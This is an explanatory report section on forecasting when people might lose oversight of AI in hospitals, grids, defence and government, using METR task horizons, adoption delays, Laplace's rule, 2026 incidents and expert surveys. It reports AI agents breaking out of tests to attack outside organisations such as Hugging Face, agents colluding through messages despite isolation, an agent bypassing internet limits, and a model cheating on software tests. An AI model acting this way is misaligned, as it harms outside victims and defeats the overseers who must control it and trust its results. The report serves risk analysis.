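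| Health care | Correct readings of mammograms when the AI suggestion was wrong | 20% to 46%, depending on experience, 2023 | None; single experiment | How often clinicians catch errors in ordinary practice |
| Energy | Time limit for moving to a backup control centre in North America | Two hours, with a yearly test | No public series | Whether operators notice bad forecasts or schedules |
| Defence | Written rules and promises | US directive, 2023; US–Chinese statement, 2024 | Not measurable from public documents | Share of attacks approved individually; time available; rejections |
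| Public administration | Time from full launch to the end of Robodebt's averaging | About 38 months, 2016 to 2019 | None; single case without AI | Error rates and correction times for current systems |

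## From capability trends and incident counts to dates

There is no public, yearly measure of human oversight, so forecasters who want to date its loss have to project something else. They usually project the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which has grown quickly and fairly steadily. This gives a date for a capability, and they must then guess how long a hospital or a ministry would take to hand over its decisions. Other forecasters instead look at how often comparable events have happened, which is difficult when the event they are forecasting may never have happened.

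### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a model's task horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do software tasks, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

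A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them much sooner. Its success rate of about 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

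*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January update with more tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days when the trend is fitted from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The change of tasks made the recent trend steeper. It lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. With the older tasks, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days.

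The newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

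### Seven doublings to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Suppose a forecaster takes a task of that length as the point at which AI could do most of a professional's job. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The number of doublings from there is

log₂(2,000 / 16) = log₂ 125 ≈ 7.

Starting from May 2026, seven doublings would bring the horizon to a working year in early 2028 if each takes 89 days (1.7 years in total), in autumn 2028 if each takes four months (2.3 years), or in early 2030 if each takes 196 days (3.8 years).

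The November figures give a similar date. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 (a factor of 50) takes about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, they take 20 months, which gives a date in the summer of 2028. But METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the agreement may be partly luck.

Both calculations also assume a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, the seven doublings take 3.2 years. If each is instead 10% shorter than the one before, they take 1.7 years. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It did not find a useful fit for an S-shaped curve, which starts exponentially and then levels off, because the data showed no slowing. When data cover only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences in them lead to very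 different estimates of the ceiling. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the past trend whether growth will slow in 2027, in 2035 or not at all.

There are arguments for a change in either direction. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its argument is based on spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Developers have raised this spending very quickly because it began as a small part of their budgets, but they cannot keep doing so once it is a large part.

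Four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The estimate covers only performance on well-specified tests. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast and says METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. The cause matters for forecast dates because a speed-up that depends on spending ends when spending stops growing, while better AI could keep shortening the doubling time. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

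### Tests that ran out of hard tasks

The starting point is also uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That range spans more than three and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, this uncertainty alone moves the final date by well over a year.

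The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To find the length at which a model starts to fail, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in the January set were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR also had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests, and its horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored those runs. METR considers neither figure reliable, and warns that any measurement above 16 hours with the January tasks is unreliable.

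Trend-based dates can also be too late. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this much too cautious (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The working-week horizon that METR reportedly measured in November is close to the top of her range. She had mostly extrapolated the slower trend, which starts in 2019, but the faster one was more accurate on software tasks.

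### Reliability and real work

A hospital would not accept a system that fails half the time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about four hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Going from four hours to a working year takes nine doublings, or three years at four months each, compared with 2.3 years when starting from the 50% horizon.

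Even an 80% success rate is low for a power grid. METR's curve allows a rough guess at the task length for higher success rates, because each halving of the length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at four hours, two halvings later, so each halving doubles them. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which takes between six and seven halvings from 16 hours and gives a task of about ten minutes. To reach a working year from there, the horizon would have to double more than 13 times, which would take about four and a half years at four months per doubling. This is an illustration, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

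METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that the tasks rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or a penalty for a single mistake. For a forecast about critical sectors, the rarity of such penalties is the most serious of these problems, because a grid operator may not be able to try again after a mistake the way a programmer usually can.

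OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how large the difference between test tasks and real work can be. The company estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The company's flagship model reportedly manages week-long test tasks, yet its agents still failed at slightly more than half of the real two-to-four-hour tasks. Results also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

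Naam uses such company data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. METR had warned that its own figures would not apply directly to company work, because it compares AI agents with people new to a project, and an experienced employee is often several times faster at the same task.

Judgement is even harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, describes one of METR's November tests, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether to override a colleague's diagnosis is probably more like these tasks than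 like repairing a program.

How much all this delays the date depends on how fast time horizons grow outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. If that holds generally, even a large gap would close quickly. An area in which models are a hundred times behind needs between six and seven extra doublings, which take a little over two years at four months each. Naam disputes this. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest, so the gap is widening. Five months of data from one company are not enough to settle the question, but another year of the same series might be.

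### How long sectors take to hand over decisions

Even a correct forecast of when AI will gain a capability would not date the loss of human oversight. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when AI can do something from when it is deployed and when society later changes. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap shows how far apart experts can place a capability and its use, but it is not a measured delay, since different wordings of the same question moved the answers by ten to 15 years.

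Actual delays vary widely. Two years may be enough if a supplier can switch on a new function in software that hospitals already use. Ten years is more plausible if each hospital has to buy a system, test it and reorganise its staff around it. Twenty is possible if a parliament has to change the law or expensive equipment has to wear out first. The table adds each of these three delays to the time that seven doublings take. All figures are years from May 2026.

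| Doubling time | No delay | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 | 3.7 | 11.7 | 21.7 |
| Four months | 2.3 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| 196 days | 3.8 | 5.8 | 13.8 | 23.8 |

The slowest doubling time makes the wait more than twice as long as the fastest if there is no delay, but only about 10% longer if there is a 20-year delay. Changing the doubling time from 89 to 196 days moves the forecast date by two years, while changing from a short delay to a long one moves it by 18 years.

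The delay is also harder to extrapolate than the doubling time, because it depends on money and politics. In 2008, about 9% of US hospitals had at least a basic electronic record system, according to the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, a federal agency. By 2015 the share was about 84%. The technology had existed for decades, but in 2009 Congress decided to pay hospitals for using it. A projection from the state of computing would have missed both the long delay and the rapid adoption that followed. Developers can also shorten the delay with a single decision, as Anthropic did when it made automated review of its coding agent's actions the default.

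A more serious problem with adding a delay to a capability date is that it assumes a sector cannot lose oversight until AI reaches a high level of capability. Most of the relevant decisions need far less than a working year, or about 2,000 hours, of autonomous effort. Triage takes a nurse a few minutes, and Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic. The capability needed for decisions like these may already exist, and a date based on a 2,000-hour horizon would be much too late.

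The date can also be too early, because a sector can adopt AI and still keep human oversight. The forecaster therefore also needs to estimate the probability that adoption removes people's ability to correct the system, which capability trends don't provide.

### The chance of something that has never happened

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases. If no sector has ever suffered a lasting loss of oversight to AI, the observed rate is zero, though the actual risk may be higher. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the probability in such cases. It assumes that the event has the same unknown probability every year, and that before seeing any evidence the forecaster considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

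After *n* years without the event, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another quiet year at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If that year is quiet too, the chance for the following one is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. To get through *m* more years, the forecaster multiplies *m* such fractions, and almost everything cancels:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

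The chance of at least one event in those *m* years is what remains, *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

With no event observed so far, the rule's probability for the next ten years depends only on when the count begins. A count from 2012, 14 years ago, when a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the current wave of AI, gives 10/25, or 40%. A count from 1956, 70 years ago, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field under its present name, gives 10/81, or about 12%. A count from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives 10/15, or 67%.

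When the record is short, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. With no years of observation, the estimate is 10/11, or 91%. Statisticians also use the Jeffreys prior, a starting assumption that gives more weight to probabilities close to 0 or 1. It lowers the 40% estimate to about 23% and the 12% estimate to about 6%.

Neither 1956 nor 2012 is an obviously correct starting year. Hospitals and banks had hardly any AI to oversee for most of the years since 1956, so the absence of a loss of oversight in those years is weak evidence of safety. The 2012 date marks a research milestone that had little immediate effect on hospitals. A forecaster could count decisions instead of years. If AI systems make nine times as many important decisions in the next ten years as they have made so far, and every decision carries the same small risk, the rule gives about a 90% chance of losing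 oversight in that period. The assumption of equal risk is also doubtful, because a sector loses oversight through habits, budgets and retirements rather than a single unlucky decision.

It is also hard to be sure that no such event has already happened, because without regular tests of oversight, a local loss could have gone unrecorded. The estimates also depend on which events the forecaster counts as comparable. Robodebt used no AI, and the government did eventually stop it, but only after years. If it counts as one event, a version of the same rule raises the estimates from 40% to 65% and from 12% to 23%.

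Laplace's rule also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, whereas the task-horizon trend assumes that capability changes rapidly. This makes the rule a poor source of dates, but it is still useful as a check. A forecaster who puts the chance of at least one case in ten years at 0.1%, or at 99%, should be able to name the evidence that justifies a figure so far from what a short, uneventful record can support. The rule's estimate applies to the whole class of cases that the forecaster has counted, so the chance for one country's hospitals would be lower.

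### The unauthorised actions of 2026

Related events happened several times in 2026, when AI agents acted without authorisation on outsiders' computer systems, mostly after escaping the limits of a test.

The largest known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

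On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest of these tests dated back to April, at least three months before the announcement. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the company disclosed a fourth incident.

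On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Another case involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

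The government and Medicare incidents affected critical sectors from outside. An intrusion into a health insurer's portal does not show that the insurer's staff can no longer correct their own AI systems. The incidents are temporary failures to control AI agents, and most involve the companies that develop AI. They are also hard to place on the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, which separates signs in controlled evaluations from incidents in production. The Hugging Face attack, for example, started as an evaluation but had a real victim.

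Incident reports contain one direct measurement of oversight, the time people took to notice a problem. OpenAI has some of the world's best-informed AI staff and complete authority over its agents, yet it took nine days to identify them as the likely attackers. A benefits office would have to notice a less obvious fault with far less expertise. However, people did notice, and they stopped the agents. A lasting loss of oversight would require people to fail at this for months or years.

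Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, argue that the hacking cases were failures of security at the companies, and that talk of rogue models shifts the blame from a company to its product. If they are right, the number of incidents mainly reflects how carefully companies run their tests, and it could fall quickly without any change in the models. The incidents would still be relevant to a forecast of human oversight, because careless supervision of a capable agent is one way people could lose oversight.

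### Why a rising count would not give a rate

A forecaster might hope to treat these incidents like road accidents, count them each year and extend the line. But the number of cases that the public hears about is a product of four things:

reported cases = agent activity × unauthorised acts per unit of activity × share that someone detects × share that someone discloses.

Only the second concerns the agents' behaviour, and the other three are changing as well. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Dollar value is an imperfect measure of activity, but if activity grows at anything like that rate, incidents will become more frequent even with no change in how each agent behaves.

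Public incident counts can rise simply because companies disclose more. Suppose 20 incidents happen every year, and companies disclose two in the first year and eight in the second. The public count quadruples even though nothing has gotten worse. The cases above came to light partly because companies chose to publish them, and in the largest one the victim disclosed it first. Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, and the attack may have led other companies to search their own records. A company that never looks for incidents will report none, so a low count can reflect either good control or poor monitoring.

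The developers also changed their systems afterwards. For *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI used lessons from the Hugging Face attack to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and it modelled the test on a failure it already knew about. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports results from a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests rank the models in opposite order, so neither gives a rate that a forecaster could safely apply to 2027.

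The incidents are still good evidence for some questions. Several cases in a few months justify a high probability that an AI agent will break into another outside organisation within the next few years, unless developers change their practices a great deal. But to estimate whether a country's hospitals will lose the ability to overrule their software, a forecaster needs to know how many such incidents there are for every lasting loss of oversight. Nobody can calculate that ratio, because there is no confirmed example of such a loss.

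Industrial safety shows the danger of assuming a fixed ratio between minor incidents and disasters. In 1931 the American insurance expert Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every serious injury at work there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many companies took this to mean that fewer small accidents would bring fewer disasters, and BP used its personal injury rate in this way. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel later found that the company had mistaken improving injury figures for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Slips and falls had different causes from the explosion. Break-ins by experimental AI agents may likewise have little in common with doctors gradually ceasing to check their software, so a year without break-ins would be weak evidence that doctors were still checking it.

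## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Capability trends and incident counts do not give a probability that people will lose oversight of a hospital or a bank, so many analysts ask experts for one. Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people. Four prominent elicitations asked about mass-casualty events, AI outside human control, human-level AI and the automation of work, but none asked when people in a critical sector would lose the practical ability to correct its AI systems.

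### From many opinions to one number

Suppose a health ministry consults a panel to get a probability for the triage question. It could invite emergency doctors, who know the work, AI researchers, who know the software, and superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters may know little about triage or AI, but they have practice in estimating the probability of uncertain events. People who already worry about AI are probably more willing to take part, so a panel of volunteers may be more pessimistic than the professions it comes from.

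The wording of survey questions matters as much as the choice of experts. If a ministry asks only whether AI will "take over" triage, one doctor will picture software that suggests a category and another will picture a ward without nurses.

In a Delphi study, a method that researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, panellists first answer alone, because in a meeting junior doctors may defer to the professor who speaks first. The organisers then remove the names and show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them. A doctor who answered 2% may learn that somebody else answered 30% because a large hospital group has already signed a contract for automated triage. She can revise her estimate or keep it, and the organisers may repeat the exercise several times. Answers usually move closer together, sometimes because people have cleared up misunderstandings and shared what they know,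 and sometimes because they have drifted towards a majority that is wrong.

The organisers then have to combine the answers. If five panellists answered 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 11%, the mean would be 6% and the median, or middle answer, would be 5%. If the last panellist had answered 91% instead, the mean would be 22%, but the median would still be 5%.

Neither method is always better. The median ignores how high the top answer is, which is sensible if that panellist misread the question but loses important information if she is the only one who has seen the contract. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds as a compromise, which gives about 12% here. The ministry could therefore publish 5%, 12% or 22% from the same five answers, depending on the method it chose.

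A single panellist can move the mean by up to 20 percentage points in a panel of five, but by at most one point in a panel of 100. If the mean of a large panel is far above its median, a sizeable minority must have given high answers, so a careful report would show both figures.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

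Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people by email or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 took part. The rest of the panel came through professional networks and a public form on which experts could nominate themselves. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than other experts.

Panellists rated 24 risks, from toxic content to AI-assisted weapons, but estimated severity only for risks in their own area of expertise. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that people cannot interpret. For each risk, these raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, as well as harms not measured in deaths or money, such as a global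 collapse of democracy.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The team deliberately did not specify those efforts, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing law.

The panel rated "dangerous capabilities" among the highest risks, meaning abilities such as deception, weapons development or hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse or malfunction. Under business as usual, the panel's mean estimate of the probability that they would cause a catastrophe was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the mean was 12%.

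The team calculated the 95% interval of 17% to 26% by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws new panels from the actual answers, using some people's answers more than once and others' not at all, and recalculates the mean each time. The interval shows how much the mean depends on which experts happened to take part. It does not mean that the true risk has a 95% chance of lying in that range, because the interval would have been very narrow if every panellist had held the same mistaken belief.

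For misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's, the experts' mean estimate fell from about 17% under business as usual to 9% with mitigations. Misalignment is the risk closest to what most researchers mean by loss of control. The experts may consider it relatively easy to reduce, but the estimate also had more room to fall because it started high, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

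Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. If these risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because they did not ask for a combined probability and the risks overlap. For example, an AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

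They also caution that their figures represent "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The panellists are specialists in AI risk with no established record as forecasters. The thresholds were also partly a matter of choice. The team used a financial threshold for catastrophe of $10 billion in a trial run, then raised it to $100 billion after learning that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They note that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

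### Delegated decisions and vulnerable sectors

Of the 24 risks, "loss of human agency and autonomy" comes much closer to loss of oversight. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI decisions that diminish human control, and 127 panellists claimed expertise in it. With pragmatic mitigations, its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe was between 5% and 10%. This range follows from the study's findings that all 24 risks stayed above 5% and that only five others stayed above 10%.

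The 5% to 10% estimate is the chance that people will lose agency by 2030 with consequences that reach the study's thresholds, such as a million deaths. A panellist could be certain that hospitals will hand over triage to AI and still give a very low figure if she expects the consequences to fall short of those thresholds. The study's definition is also broader than loss of oversight, since it includes people who feel disempowered or whose mental abilities decline. An investor who lets an app choose all her shares has given up some agency, but her bank's staff may still have full oversight of the bank's own systems.

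The scale may also have biased severity ratings towards sudden disasters. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts can picture its thresholds more easily for security threats than for gradual social change. Their results for "overreliance and unsafe use", the risk that includes automation bias, fit this concern. It ranked eighth out of 24 when all panellists chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth when the relevant specialists rated severity. The panel may worry about harms that the scale does not fully capture, although the gap could also reflect the fact that different people answered the two questions.

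The panel then rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, from one to five. Information (which includes media, telecommunications and data processing), finance and national security were rated the most vulnerable overall. Finance scored high for fraud, security flaws and failures of AI systems. Health care had a median rating of four for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* grouped utilities with shops and transport, so energy had no rating of its own. Public administration and national security were separate sectors.

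Vulnerability here combines how much a sector uses or depends on AI with how badly a failure would hurt it. A bank can score five on both and still have staff who catch nearly every error. The ratings therefore help show where a loss of oversight would do the most damage, but not how likely that loss is.

### Major harm by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with new questions in each wave. In the ninth, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely it was that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 62% from experts, 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public.

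Assuming that such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Without that assumption, the experts' chances fall to roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, calculated by multiplying their 62% by the conditional figures. These are approximations, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the respondents' individual products.

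Respondents most often named AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes, followed by military systems. The infrastructure answers concern the same systems as a forecast about oversight in energy, but they predict harm rather than a loss of the ability to correct it. If a faulty AI schedule blacks out a city for a night and 60 people die, the event counts, even if engineers find the fault in minutes and never lose control of the grid. A major accident could strengthen oversight, since governments often respond to disasters with stricter rules.

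The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts answered separately for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
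|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is accurate for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though both figures are small. Forecasters who imagine rapid progress may also imagine companies racing one another and governments failing to keep up. Part of the added risk may come from those conditions, so the comparison does not show that faster progress alone would multiply the risk by five.

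The two scenarios would be useful in a question about oversight because they would separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about what hospitals and banks will do with AI. In the rationales for the catastrophe question, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. A triage question with the same two scenarios would show how much they think faster progress would affect clinical review.

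Another question in the same wave shows how much a forecast can depend on a detail of wording. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models were already public, but someone who read only a summary of the forecast would probably think it had come true.

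LEAP's figures are also hard to reconcile with those of the Delphi study. LEAP's experts put the chance of 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031, from any AI cause, at roughly 16%. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, by September 2030, at 21.5%, although its threshold for deaths was a million and one might expect a much lower figure. However, the Delphi scale also included harms that LEAP left out, such as the collapse of democracy, and its business-as-usual scenario excluded new safety measures. The Delphi study also reported a mean, which a minority of high answers can pull up, while LEAP reported a median. Without the individual answers to both surveys, nobody can work out how much of the difference reflects disagreement about the risk.

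For its next wave, the institute planned to ask about the benefits of AI.

### What US officials expect

The Institute for Security and Technology, which also devised the warning scale for loss of control, surveyed people who work on US national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach rather than people chosen at random. The researchers sent 350 invitations through professional networks and referrals, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were current or former government staff. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, supported the work.

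The median respondent put the probability that AI "operates outside human control within ten years" at 33%. This question is closer to loss of oversight than one about death tolls, but its wording alone could describe anything from one experimental agent escaping for a weekend to a permanent takeover. By the milder reading, the event happened while the survey was open, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although the public learned of the attack only the day after the survey closed.

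The officials' other answers suggest that most of them had something milder than a takeover in mind. While 87% gave at least a 10% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, only one in four gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050. Many must therefore think that AI could operate outside human control without causing a catastrophe, even over the longer period.

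The median also doesn't show how divided the respondents were. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report clusters at both extremes, so few respondents may believe the chance is near the median of 33%. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the same answers under the headline *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans lose control*. The headline is accurate, but it would give readers a very different impression of the survey from the equally accurate statement that a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 75% or more.

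Respondents also ranked the top threats from AI to national security, a question that bears more directly on oversight. People gradually ceding agency to AI systems was among the top three for 39% of respondents, compared with 72% for misuse by adversaries. The rankings don't show how likely respondents thought each threat was. An official may put gradual loss of agency third because she considers it likely, or because she considers it unlikely but disastrous.

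The officials also judged whether operators could detect that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. These are almost the same abilities that define human oversight. About 48% answered that it depends entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. These answers don't show when oversight might be lost. If it does depend on implementation, a single probability for "the energy sector" would average over utilities that test their operators every month and utilities that never do. Forecasters would do better to estimate the share of utilities that will fail such a test.

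### How wording moves the answer

AI Impacts, a research project in California, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Its autumn 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, but the opinions are about three years old.

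Respondents to this survey, which Sarma and colleagues cite, gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of fully automated labour only by 2116. Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The two dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

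One possible reason for the gap is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for the full automation of labour, respondents considered several specific occupations, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons or judges may find full automation harder to imagine than someone asked about "tasks" in general. If so, the gap arises because people respond differently to two descriptions of nearly the same future.

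The dates respondents give also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, and others for the probability after a fixed number of years, such as 20. The fixed-year version led to later dates. The answers also changed between editions. In just one year, from the 2022 survey to the 2023 survey, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for labour from 2164 to 2116.

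The same survey contains a logical inconsistency on a subject closer to loss of oversight. One randomly chosen group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Every case covered by the second question is also covered by the first, so the second median should have been no higher than the first.

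Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a specific cause makes a disaster easier to picture. In a survey of experts about triage, a question that describes tired nurses, a vendor's contract and a four-second time limit may well lead to a higher estimated probability of losing oversight than one that only asks whether clinicians will still be able to overrule the software.

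The means for those two groups were about 16% and 19%, well above the medians. For one question, using the mean instead of the median raised the headline figure from 5% to 16%, a bigger difference than that between the two wordings.

### How close these events come to loss of oversight

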